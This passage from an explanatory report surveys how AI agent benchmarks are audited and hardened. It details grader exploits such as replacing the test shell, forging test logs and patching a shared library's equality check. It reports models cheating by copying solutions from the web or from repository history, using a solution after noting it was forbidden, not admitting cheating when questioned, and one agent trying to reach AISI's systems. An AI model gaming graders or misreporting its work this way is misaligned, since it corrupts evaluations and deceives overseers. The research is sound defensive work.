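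Safeguards in commercial models can also interrupt an audit. *Who Grades the Agent?* reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attacked the original graders of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE. The model's safeguards intervened in 264 of 360 attempts. Of the 96 attempts that finished, 71 (74%) passed without solving the task, or 20% of all attempts. The paper describes the sample as too small for a general claim. An auditor should not count an attempt that safeguards stopped as evidence that the grader is secure.

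Audits can also report problems that aren't real. According to BenchJack's instructions, its static tools produce false alarms, especially for weak string matching and attacks on judging models, so the agent should check each finding against the surrounding code. A lighter version, which runs as a single set of instructions inside a coding agent, has fewer checks and sometimes reports flaws that don't exist. Even the full version records flaws in its ledger before any exploit has confirmed them, so the exploits are much stronger evidence than the total of 219.

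The most common error in an audit like that of Zhong and colleagues is to mistake an honest solution for a hack. A quarter of the 4,848 passing runs in the second stage were honest solutions, even though the prompt had told the models to cheat. Claude Opus 4.6 produced most of these, with 1,027 honest solutions and 1,119 hacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 38 honest solutions and 1,495 hacks. The team used a judging model to remove the honest runs, then manually checked the first 49 tasks with a reported hack and found no mistakes. With a sample of that size, the judge could still be wrong about as many as 6% of the tasks.

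### The risk of publishing exploits

People could use a published exploit, or a tool that writes new ones, to cheat on a public leaderboard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and the more serious danger that someone could use BenchJack to look for ways into the computers that run evaluations. They still expect its release to do more good than harm, because benchmark builders can use it to find and fix flaws early. Zhong and colleagues rate the risk from their own work as low because they used only publicly available models, so it adds little to what an attacker could already do.

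*Who Grades the Agent?* takes the most open position and promises to release every attack that passed, so that maintainers can check and repair the affected tasks. It argues that the attacks can harm only the scores on two benchmarks, that earlier audits had already made the weaknesses public, and that Terminal-Bench has released four newer versions since 2.0, the latest with a stronger grader. This argument is persuasive for a benchmark with active maintainers but weaker for one that people still quote and nobody maintains, because a published exploit could reach later models through web searches or training data while the flaw remains unfixed.

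## Repairing a grader and testing the repair

After an audit produces a working exploit, the benchmark's maintainers can patch the flaw and rerun the exploit to see whether it fails. Wang and colleagues did this for the ten benchmarks they had broken with BenchJack, using a coding agent to make the patches. As a harder test, they then had BenchJack attack each patched benchmark from scratch.

After the patches, nearly all the original exploits stopped working. But BenchJack found a new exploit for every benchmark, and the patches cut the hack rate by more than half on only four.

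| Benchmark | Tasks the new exploit passed | How it got past the patch |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 (100%) | Wrote a winning score before the clean-up script ran |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 (99%) | Matched the test data to the public Kaggle data |
| Terminal-Bench | 228 of 241 (95%) | Replaced the shell that runs the tests |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 (90%) | Padded its fake tools past the size limit for deletion |
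| SWE-bench Verified | 400 of 500 (80%) | Hid its code in an ordinary project file |
| NetArena | 3,487 of 5,030 (69%) | Altered a library that the grader also uses |
| SWE-bench Pro | 171 of 731 (23%) | Used test settings in subfolders and a fake Python program |
| AgentBench | 135 of 903 (15%) | Replaced programs that the checking scripts call |
| OSWorld | 29 of 369 (8%) | Waited three times, then declared the task infeasible |
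| WebArena | 52 of 812 (6%) | Listed every number from 0 to 999 |

Before the patches, the exploits had passed a third of the tasks in AgentBench and nearly all of those in the other nine benchmarks. FrontierSWE's 100% is partly an artefact, because the real software images were unavailable and several test scripts stopped early on the substitutes, before the clean-up could run.

AgentBench's original reported hack rate was probably too low. The first exploit passed only database tasks, while the new one passed 135 operating-system tasks. If those tasks were vulnerable from the start, the true original rate was at least 48%.

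### Why patches fail in a shared environment

In NetArena's main application, the agent writes Python code that edits a graph of a computer network, and the grader runs that code inside its own process. The first exploit replaced the grader's checking function, so the patch made the grader restore its own functions after running the agent's code. But the agent's code and the grader also share one copy of a graph library. The new exploit adds a single line that makes the library's test for matching graphs always return "true", so the grader accepts wrong answers even though its own code is intact.

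Such a patch works only if the defender protects every library and program the grader depends on, because an attacker can exploit any one left unprotected. On Terminal-Bench, the patch put secret random markers around the test output so that the grader would ignore anything printed outside them. The agent had administrator rights in the same container, so it replaced the shell with a fake one that printed a passing result between the genuine markers.

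On SWE-bench Verified, the patch rejected any submission that added `conftest.py` or similar settings files. The new exploit put its code in an ordinary module, which runs when the tests import the project. Forbidding more files would not solve this, because agents have to change ordinary modules to fix bugs.

SWE-bench Pro's stronger patches cut off the network, made the grader's folder read-only and moved the program that reads the test log outside the container. The new exploit passed none of the 465 non-Python tasks but 64% of the 266 Python tasks. The tests that wrote the log still ran alongside the agent's code, so the exploit could forge the log before the protected program read it.

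When the grader depends on an environment that the agent controlled, maintainers should therefore redesign the pipeline instead of patching it again. For Terminal-Bench, Wang and colleagues recommend grading in a separate container. NetArena would need to run the agent's code in a separate process and replace the exposed questions. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, already has some of this protection. It runs the agent's code under a user account that cannot write the score file or read the expected outputs, and it stops the agent's processes before computing the score.

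Separating the grader from the agent would not fix MLE-bench, because its answers come from public data. The patch removed the private answers from the agent's container, but the exploit downloaded the original Kaggle data and matched the rows by ID. Wang and colleagues propose anonymous IDs, but these may not be enough, since their exploit matched rows by content in competitions where the IDs had already changed. Unpublished test data would be safer.

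### Three rounds of attack and repair

Wang and colleagues then repeated the cycle of patching and attacking on the four benchmarks where patches had worked best: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds, the hack rate was below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The rates on WebArena and OSWorld had already fallen below 10% in the single-round test, so the later rounds made the most difference on SWE-bench Pro and AgentBench. The team did not try the repeated cycle on the six benchmarks with weaker designs.

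The team reported hack rates for the patched benchmarks but not whether honest solutions still passed. This matters because a grader that rejects everything has a hack rate of zero. One OSWorld patch gives a score of zero on any task whose expected answer comes from the agent's own machine. This stops agents from forging both their result and the expected answer, but it also fails agents that do the task properly.

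### Adding a solver to the loop

Zhong and colleagues built a loop that checks for this problem using three agents: a hacker that attacks the grader, a fixer that repairs it, and a solver that does the task honestly.

1. Before the loop starts, the solver gets up to four attempts at the original task. If it never passes, the team leaves the task out.
2. The hacker gets up to three attempts to pass without doing the work. Later attempts can draw on summaries of the earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop stops.
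3. The fixer reads the record of a successful attack and edits a copy of the grader to block it. If the hacker actually solved the task, the fixer can say so and leave the grader alone.
4. The solver attempts the task with the new grader. If it passes, the repair becomes permanent. Otherwise the loop discards the repair and gives the fixer the record of the failure.
5. The hacker attacks the repaired grader, for up to ten rounds in all.

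The hacker can read the grader's source code for most of the loop, so a weaker model may find exploits that a stronger model might find without the code. Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the results against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a comparison of versions of the loop on Terminal-Bench, the full loop reduced the success rate of known exploits from 52% to 40%. When the hacker could not read the code, the rate rose to 56%. They suggest that this hacker never found such exploits, and that the fixer's repairs added shell commands that the exploits could hijack.

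Fixers on different tasks also share repairs through a common code repository. Each fixer is supposed to publish only general repairs, such as protection for the timer that measures a program's speed, and the others can copy them. KernelBench's 100 basic tasks all use the same grader, so a repair found on one task can protect the rest. The final grader for the first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

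### Results on KernelBench and Terminal-Bench

The table shows the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts that passed. The attacker received a description of a published method for known exploits, but had to find its own method for new attacks.

| Type of attempt | KernelBench before | KernelBench after | Terminal-Bench before | Terminal-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exploits | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
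| New attacks | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest solutions | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

KernelBench was easier to protect because the fixers all improved one grader, which the team then tested on a single task. The Terminal-Bench result covers 77 tasks with different tests, so shared repairs could protect only what those tests had in common.

The known exploits for Terminal-Bench were also harder to block. Human researchers had devised all eight. They hijack programs that the grader depends on, and the tests still ran in the agent's container. The most successful exploit leaves a program running that overwrites the test script when it appears. The repairs reduced its success rate only from 87% to 73%. An attacker needs just one working exploit, and 92% of the tasks were still vulnerable to at least one of the eight after the repairs.

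Changing the grader cannot repair some tasks. One Terminal-Bench task is to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times, but from inside the container the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

### Graders that reject valid work

The KernelBench grader accepted 98% of honest solutions only because of an extra repair after the loop had finished. To save effort, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver on this benchmark with a fixed reference solution. That solution never used `load_inline`, the standard way to submit custom graphics-chip code and the one shown in the task instructions, so it still passed when the fixer blocked `load_inline` along with the exploits. The loop's final grader stopped every attack in the test but also rejected every honest solution from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

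Attack rates during the loop were low partly because the checks were too strict. After the fifth round, only 5% of known exploits passed, but no honest solutions passed either. When the team relaxed the two checks that were blocking valid work, 41% of the known exploits passed. By the eighth round, the other defences blocked every known exploit without those two checks.

An overly strict grader can also favour one model over another. In round 11, a fixer noticed that `load_inline` was broken and repaired it. The grader then accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions but only 22% of Claude's, because Claude's solutions tended to manage a mathematics library in a way that another defence had broken. Within two rounds, the fixer had copied the faulty defence back from the shared repository, and both rates were zero again. The team then showed a fixer one valid solution that the grader had rejected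 and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. This raised the rates to 98% and 92% without letting any of the test attacks through.

A model served as the solver on Terminal-Bench, but honest passes still fell by 11 percentage points. In a task that required debugging a logistic regression program, the fixer added a test that compared the program's gradients with a reference. The test caught agents that faked a successful result, but it also rejected valid solutions that used a slightly different objective. One successful solve shows only that the new grader accepts at least one approach. *Multi-step SWE* also attacked its own graders and tested each new check against the attack and the reference solutions, but this testing could likewise miss checks that reject other valid solutions.

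Maintainers may also need to loosen a grader that was too strict from the start. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After repairs to the instructions, graders and environments, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. Terminal-Bench's *harbor index*, a selection of hard tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, excluded about a third of the hardest candidate tasks because they were broken. In one, the agent waited for simulated events that never happened, so every attempt timed out.

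### Separating the grader first

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues published a version of the loop that moves the grader before trying to patch it. Their program runs the reference solution, records the files that solution changes, and uses them to list the files to copy into a new grading sandbox. The fixer can then change the list as well as the grader. They call this **weak-to-strong hardening** because a weaker model repairs graders that must withstand stronger models.

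Each repair has to pass three checks. A reviewing model looks for changes that weaken the tests or alter the task, the program replays stored honest solutions, and a new solver attempts the task without seeing the grader. In one task, the repaired grader accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected the new solver's solution, which needed a file missing from the list. The fixer added the file to the list and kept its defence.

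The team ran this loop with GPT-5.6-Luna on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks for about $1.45 per task. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that passed at each stage. It also includes a version of the loop that left the grader in the agent's container.

| Version of the benchmark | Honest solutions | New attacks | Known exploits | Attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
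| Separated grader | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separated grader and loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Loop only | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |

Separation accounted for most of the reduction in known exploits, while the loop alone barely reduced them. This supports redesigning the pipeline before patching it. But separation made little difference against attackers who could read the grader's code, because they could exploit weak tests without tampering with anything. Separation and the loop together reduced these attackers' success rate to 63.1%, and more than half of the loop's improvement came in the first two of 15 rounds.

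Here too, leaving out the safeguards for honest work would have made the grader look more secure. Without the three checks, attacks with the grader's code succeeded 57.5% of the time, but the pass rate for honest work fell to 71.2%.

The success rate of Opus 5's new attacks also fell on the other two benchmarks, from 93% to 0% on KernelBench and from 90% to 35% on SETA. When Opus 5 had the grader's code, it still succeeded in 81% of attempts on KernelBench and 74% on SETA. Zhong and colleagues had tested their own KernelBench repairs only against attackers without the code, so their 0% result does not show that the grader would resist an attacker who had read it.

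### What "no exploit found" means

Both projects call a grader "robust" when the hacker fails three times in a row, though Zeng and colleagues add conditions and warn that the label is not a security guarantee. Three failures are weak evidence of robustness. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, all three fail with probability (1 − q)³, so a hacker with a 30% success rate would fail three times in a row about a third of the time.

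The same caution applies to the tests after the loop. Across the three benchmarks, Opus 5 had originally hacked 295 tasks without seeing the grader's code. After the repairs, it failed to hack 201 of them, but it had only three attempts at each. More attempts would give a better estimate of how many tasks Opus 5 can still hack, but not of how many a model that tries different methods could hack.

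The grader for one KernelBench task went through five repairs. The task asks for a fast program to average a large array of numbers on a graphics chip. The hacker, GPT-5.6-Terra, first overwrote the reference answers with zeros and submitted zeros. Later it submitted a program that gave correct answers when the grader checked them but did almost no work when the grader timed it. The fixer made the grader check the timed answers too. The hacker then computed the answer once and reused it, so the fixer changed the input for every run. The next three attacks failed, and the loop marked the grader as robust. Opus 5 then moved the calculation to the computer's main processor, where the grader's timer did not measure it.

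## Reading transcripts to see how passes were earned

Even a well-repaired grader checks only what a run produces, so it will pass an agent that submitted an answer it had looked up. The lookup usually appears in the transcript. Attacking a benchmark before release reveals which shortcuts exist, but only transcripts of real runs show whether agents took them.

Transcripts are hard to review because there is so much to read. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) collected 1,518 runs containing about 168,000 messages for *Every Model Cheats*, a study of hacking tasks at the AI security company Dreadnode. Reviewers therefore have a language model search the transcripts first, and people check what it finds.

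### How a review works

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a typical system, built by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Three reviewing models each receive the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. For each suspected case, they give a justification, a confidence from 1 to 10, and the numbers of the messages where a person can check it. A separate flag marks cheating that led directly to a pass. CAISI kept cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people confirmed every case of successful cheating it reported.

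Early versions of the system deliberately flagged too much, including every internet search. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, false alarms were easy to reduce later, but a missed type of behaviour might never be discovered. The reviewing models became much more reliable once they had the intended solution.

Reviewers need to read transcripts most carefully on hacking tasks, where honest work can look like cheating. In a "capture-the-flag" task, the agent must break into a system and find a secret string called the flag. Getting the target server to run a command that prints the flag is a legitimate attack, but it is cheating for the agent to run the same command in its own sandbox to find a copy that somebody left there.

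Kouremetis and colleagues found that their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages. They added a program that searches for fixed patterns, such as the name of a hacking competition in a web query. When the program flagged an action that the judge had not, the judge reviewed it again, and a person resolved any remaining disagreements.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from several evaluation organisations including CAISI and its British counterpart, advises reading some transcripts by hand before building any such tool. Good places to start are passes with suspiciously few steps and agents that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones. The reviewing model should quote the passage it relies on, because models sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. People should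 then label a sample that includes runs the model didn't flag, to find out what it missed. For very long runs, *Transect* (2026) describes software that lays out a run turn by turn, labels what the agent was doing and links each label to the source.

### What model judges miss

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built model-based scanners for four kinds of flaw and compared the results with human grades. One scanner looked for runs in which the agent could access the answer. It found 70% of the cases that people had confirmed when it used GPT-5.4, and 42% when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The published accuracy figures imply that about 40% of GPT-5.4's flags and about 60% of Sonnet's were correct.

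Many false alarms came from missing context. The scanners flagged almost every run on CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities, probably because its tasks require agents to seek out information they aren't supposed to have. The detection rates may also be too high, because the human graders could see the scanners' output while they worked and may have looked less carefully at runs with no flag. Dubois and colleagues advise against letting graders see this output.

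How much a review that finds nothing can show therefore depends on its detection rate. Suppose 5% of runs contain a violation and the scanner catches half of them. Each transcript then has a 2.5% chance of producing a correct flag, and a review of 120 transcripts would produce none about 5% of the time. So Mohl and colleagues set 120 transcripts as the minimum for ruling out a 5% violation rate with a scanner of that quality. For human readers who catch 80% of violations, the minimum is 75.

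Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable substitute for reading its transcript. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) questioned models after hacking evaluations, and *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. But the models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, so reviewers have to check the agent's actions directly.

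### From a shortcut to a misleading score

A suspicious action doesn't prove that a score is wrong. Shao and colleagues, who introduced the idea of protocol validity, call a score misleading only when there is evidence that a shortcut was exposed, that it affected the result, and that the grader gave credit. They call this chain **Expose → Exploit → Mislead**.

The sorting-network run from AutoLab has all three links. The task's metadata pointed to the known optimum of 60 comparisons for 16 inputs, the agent submitted that network, and the grader gave it 1.0. The second link would be missing if the agent had read the published design but submitted a worse one of its own, and the third would be missing if it had copied the design and scored zero.

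A model, GPT-5.5 by default, judges each case by this standard and must cite the transcript, the submission and the grader's record. Shao and colleagues then check that the cited events, files and lines exist. They call the difference between the scores with and without the shortcut the **Mislead gap**:

G = exploit score − intended score

In the task where the data listed causes before their effects, the gap G was 0.639 − 0.018 = 0.621. The sorting-network run has no published gap because nobody had a comparable score from an agent that actually searched. Auditors can therefore establish that a score is misleading even when they can't measure by how much.

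Shao and colleagues applied the method to 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. Their counts add up to 431 positive cases, or 18%, but this overall rate means little because the samples differ so much:

- Frontier Science supplied 331 of the 431. These were 67.0% of the 494 passing runs audited there, with similar rates for GPT-5.5 (65.0%) and Kimi-K2.6 (69.7%).
- AutoLab's rate was almost the same, 66.7%, but it counts tasks that contained a shortcut, not misleading runs.
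- SWE-bench Verified had 23 positives in 106 runs, which the team had selected because they looked suspicious.
- Five of the audited sets had no positives at all.

The Frontier Science figure may be somewhat low. People labelled 53 runs by hand and found that the agent had copied from the source paper in 38 of them. The judge flagged 29 of those 38, missed nine, and wrongly flagged two other runs.

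### Whether recalling an answer is cheating

In three of those 53 runs, the agent gave a memorised answer without using any tools, and Shao and colleagues treated these runs as outside the audit's scope. The agent in the sorting-network run may also have written the design from memory, but they counted that run as misleading because the task itself pointed to a published optimum.

Mohl and colleagues found a similar case on CVE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a data-viewing program with a secret key that the program's developers had written into its public code. The agent hadn't looked the key up during the run and seemed to know it from training. Both scanners and the human grader rated this a *potential* violation, the second-lowest of four grades, because it was unclear whether using the key counted as a leak or as fair use of public knowledge.

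AISI defines cheating as an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Remembering something hardly fits that definition, and an agent can't follow a rule against knowing a fact. The score may still be misleading, depending on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. The CVE-Bench pass is reasonable evidence of skill at attacking software with known flaws, since knowing a published key is part of that skill. But an agent's knowledge of the best sorting network is no evidence that it could discover one.

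Reviewers should record apparent recall separately from cheating. Recall often leaves no trace in a transcript, so new tasks are a better defence against it than closer reading.

### Why the reported rates differ so much

Evaluators have published cheating rates from under 1% to 67%. In late 2025, CAISI searched its old transcripts and found few cases where cheating had succeeded. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 had passed three times and o3 once by finding a solution online. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 had twice copied from a newer version of the code, and o4-mini had passed five tasks with patches that satisfied the tests without really fixing the bug. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded.

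In 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported that frontier models hacked the reward in 0.7% of runs on its general task suite and in over 30% on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Kouremetis and colleagues cite both rates. The 30% figure applies only to RE-Bench and to models that are now well over a year old, though it often appears without mention of the benchmark.

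Kouremetis and colleagues reported the highest rate of cheating for hacking tasks. They ran 22 models once each on 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty, with web search available and no instruction against cheating. Of the 210 passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models tried it at least once. AISI found that all five models it tested tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

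| Evaluator | Tasks | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | General suite | Runs with reward hacking | 0.7% |
| METR, 2025 | RE-Bench | Runs with reward hacking | Over 30% |
| AISI, 2026 | Its own hacking tasks | Runs with an attempt | 7.8–14.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, 2026 | 23 Cybench tasks | Runs with an attempt | 33.0% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, 2026 | 23 Cybench tasks | Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% |
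| Shao and colleagues, 2026 | Frontier Science | Passes with a misleading score | 67.0% |

The reported cheating rates differ partly because they count different things. The 78 cheated passes on Cybench are 37.1% of passes but only 15.4% of all 506 runs. Including failed cheating attempts raises the total to 167 runs, or 33.0%, which is the figure comparable to AISI's. Cheating attempts don't necessarily affect published scores. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and knows of no successful cheating in those results.

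The detectors also use different definitions of cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues count a web query for a task's solution as cheating even if it returns nothing, so the search may not have contributed to some of their 78 passes. They cite an earlier audit of Cybench that counted only successful runs, and treated a search as cheating only if the agent obtained a published solution. It found cheating in 16 of 464 passes, or 3.4%.

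Internet access matters a great deal when solutions are online. Of the 167 runs in which a model tried to cheat, 161 involved the web. Cheating rates also varied by task. At least 80% of the models tried to cheat on two of the 23 tasks, while none did on another. Five of the tasks had at least three passes each in these runs, but none of those passes was honest.

Models also differ in how often they try to cheat. Claude Opus 4.8 tried on 65.2% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 on 21.7% and DeepSeek-R1-0528 on none. Each model ran each task only once, so a difference of four tasks or fewer between two models could be due to chance. Neither this study nor AISI's found that more capable models cheat more, and AISI attributes the differences between models largely to how developers trained them.

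### Instructions against cheating

Kouremetis and colleagues repeated their runs with two instructions. The standard one told the agent to solve the task legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the test environment. The severe one listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them meant automatic failure.

| Instruction | Runs with an attempt | Passes that involved cheating | Tasks passed without cheating |
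|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 37.1% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 14.7% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 5.9% | 34.4% |

The instructions took almost no effort to add. They sharply reduced cheating, and agents solved more tasks honestly, so some agents had evidently been able to do the work they had skipped.

The instructions also account for some of the difference from AISI's results, since AISI's tasks come with rules. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of AISI's runs. In the Dreadnode study, its rate was 56.5% with no instruction, 30.4% with the standard instruction and 8.7% with the severe one. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, AISI's rate also falls between the Dreadnode rates for no instruction and the severe instruction. Cheating rates are therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the prompt.

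Even under the severe instruction, however, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. The number of runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, but the number in which agents searched the test environment for the flag rose from 15 to 20. Seven models searched the environment this way only after receiving the severe instruction, which may have given some of them the idea because it lists the places where an answer might be.

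In one run under the severe instruction, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a published solution and wrote that it should not read it. About 80 messages later, after more failed attempts, it opened the solution and used it to get the flag.

A vague or overly broad rule can also distort the measurement, because the score then partly reflects how each model interprets the rule. CAISI had told agents on CVE-Bench not to look up any further details of the vulnerability, although it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. The new rule permits the download and forbids looking up analyses or exploits. CAISI advises stating exactly the rules that evaluators will enforce, then discarding or failing runs that break them. It has cut off internet access in its coding evaluations and limited it to approved sites and software installation in its hacking evaluations.

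Technical limits like these protect outside systems as well as the score. In one AISI evaluation, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. In July 2026, an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, raised similar concerns about agents affecting systems outside a test.

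### Two ways to correct a score

Once reviewers have found cheated passes, the simplest correction is to count them as failures. In the Dreadnode runs without an instruction, agents passed 41.5% of the time and 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so

41.5% × (1 − 0.371) = 26.1%

Kouremetis and colleagues define the solve rate as the share of runs that passed with no sign of cheating, and they want evaluators to report it next to the pass rate. They describe GPT-5.4's score as inflated fivefold because only two of its ten passes counted as solves.

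That description is too strong if it refers to what the model can do, because an agent that searched for a solution might have passed the task without searching. With the standard instruction, GPT-5.4 passed nine tasks honestly. Claude Opus 4.8 is a more extreme case. It passed 19 of the 23 tasks without an instruction, but only eight of them honestly, so the correction lowers its score from 83% to 35%. With the standard instruction it passed 20 tasks, none with any sign of cheating. With the severe instruction it passed 14, which is still well above the eight it passed honestly without an instruction.

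For all 22 models together, discounting lowers the pass rate by 15.4 points. The honest pass rate under the severe instruction was 34.4%, 7.1 points below the original 41.5%. This comparison is closer to the Mislead gap, though the shortcuts were still available and the review may have missed some cheating.

A better estimate comes from closing the leak and running the agent again, as happened with IQuest-Coder, an open-weight coding model. SWE-bench tasks come from projects that record their full history in Git, a version-control system. If the container includes changes made after the bug report, an agent can find the human fix and copy it. The benchmark's builders had written code to remove those later changes, but it missed some. On the discussion site Hacker News, members of the SWE-bench team called this a classic bug, said they had patched it, and noted that only recent models seemed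 to exploit it.

IQuest-Coder's developers had used outdated containers that still had the leak. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a technical review of the model, they first reported 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, then 76.2% after a rerun in the official environment. By a widely repeated count, the model had copied from the repository's history in 24.4% of the original transcripts, so the 5.2-point drop looks surprisingly small.

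The two figures are compatible. On 500 tasks, 24.4% is 122 runs. If all 122 passed, counting them as failures would lower the score from 81.4% to 57.0%. In the rerun the model passed 381 tasks, 26 fewer than the original 407. If nothing else changed between the runs, it solved the other 96 of the 122 tasks without the history. The 96 is a rough estimate, because some of the runs that copied may have failed and results vary from one run to the next.

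Discounting the passes that relied on the leak gives the share of the original run that is direct evidence of ability, and anyone with the transcripts can do it. A rerun estimates what the model would have scored without the leak, which is usually what a reader comparing models wants to know, but it requires access to the model and the original settings.

The rerun also has to block every route to the answer. In one SWE-bench Pro run that Shao and colleagues audited, the agent downloaded the project's public repository, searched its history for the fix and checked out the corrected files. Deleting the history inside the container would not have stopped this. Epoch AI therefore removes all history after the bug report and blocks network access when it runs SWE-bench Verified. Neither measure stops a model from remembering the fix, so IQuest-Coder's score of 76.2% may still include some answers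 the model had seen in training.

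## Comparing scores with work outside the benchmark

Even if an auditor reads every transcript and finds that an agent earned all its passes honestly, the passes don't show that a software project's maintainers would use its patches. Maintainers also want code that is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features working, and a benchmark's tests check only part of that. To measure how many passing patches maintainers would use, researchers have to ask people who do this work to judge them.

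### What maintainers accepted

In a study published in March 2026, METR compared SWE-bench Verified scores with the judgments of project maintainers. Four maintainers (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed patches as if deciding whether to merge them into their projects. The three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31 to check whether the tests had rejected valid work. Those 31 patches covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected valid work on only one task. METR therefore assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests.

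Maintainers can be inconsistent or strict when they review patches, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. It did not tell them which patches people had written. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

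On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps are enough to recover the averages. If a is the test score and m the unadjusted acceptance rate, then

a − m = 34.9 and a − m/0.68 = 24.2

which gives a ≈ 58% and m ≈ 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR describes the result as roughly half of the passing patches being unfit to merge. By these averages, the share is about 42% with the adjustment and 61% without it.

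The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches, and METR's error bars don't account for this uncertainty. The true acceptance rate for human patches could be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. The gap also varied across the three projects, from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest.

The maintainers gave a main reason for most rejections. Some patches did not fix the reported problem or had bugs of their own, and others broke unrelated code. Many worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Better tests could catch the patches that don't fix the problem, which are false passes, but a working patch in poor style is a true pass and would pass even a perfect test suite.

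The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time:

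| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The individual figures are rough because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length and METR had to extrapolate. But the horizons based on tests were clearly much longer than those based on maintainers' judgments.

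The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

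METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after review. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally use and may have recognised some of the human patches. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents.

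The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, argued that such gaps close quickly because AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon, as judged by maintainers, would take 8 to 16 months to grow from 8 minutes to 50. The 24-point gap is therefore a poor estimate for the agents of late 2026, but the reasons for it still apply to any score based only on tests.

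### Paid freelance projects

Another approach is to drop the automated grader and use work that somebody paid for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The team published only ten projects, to keep the answers out of training data.

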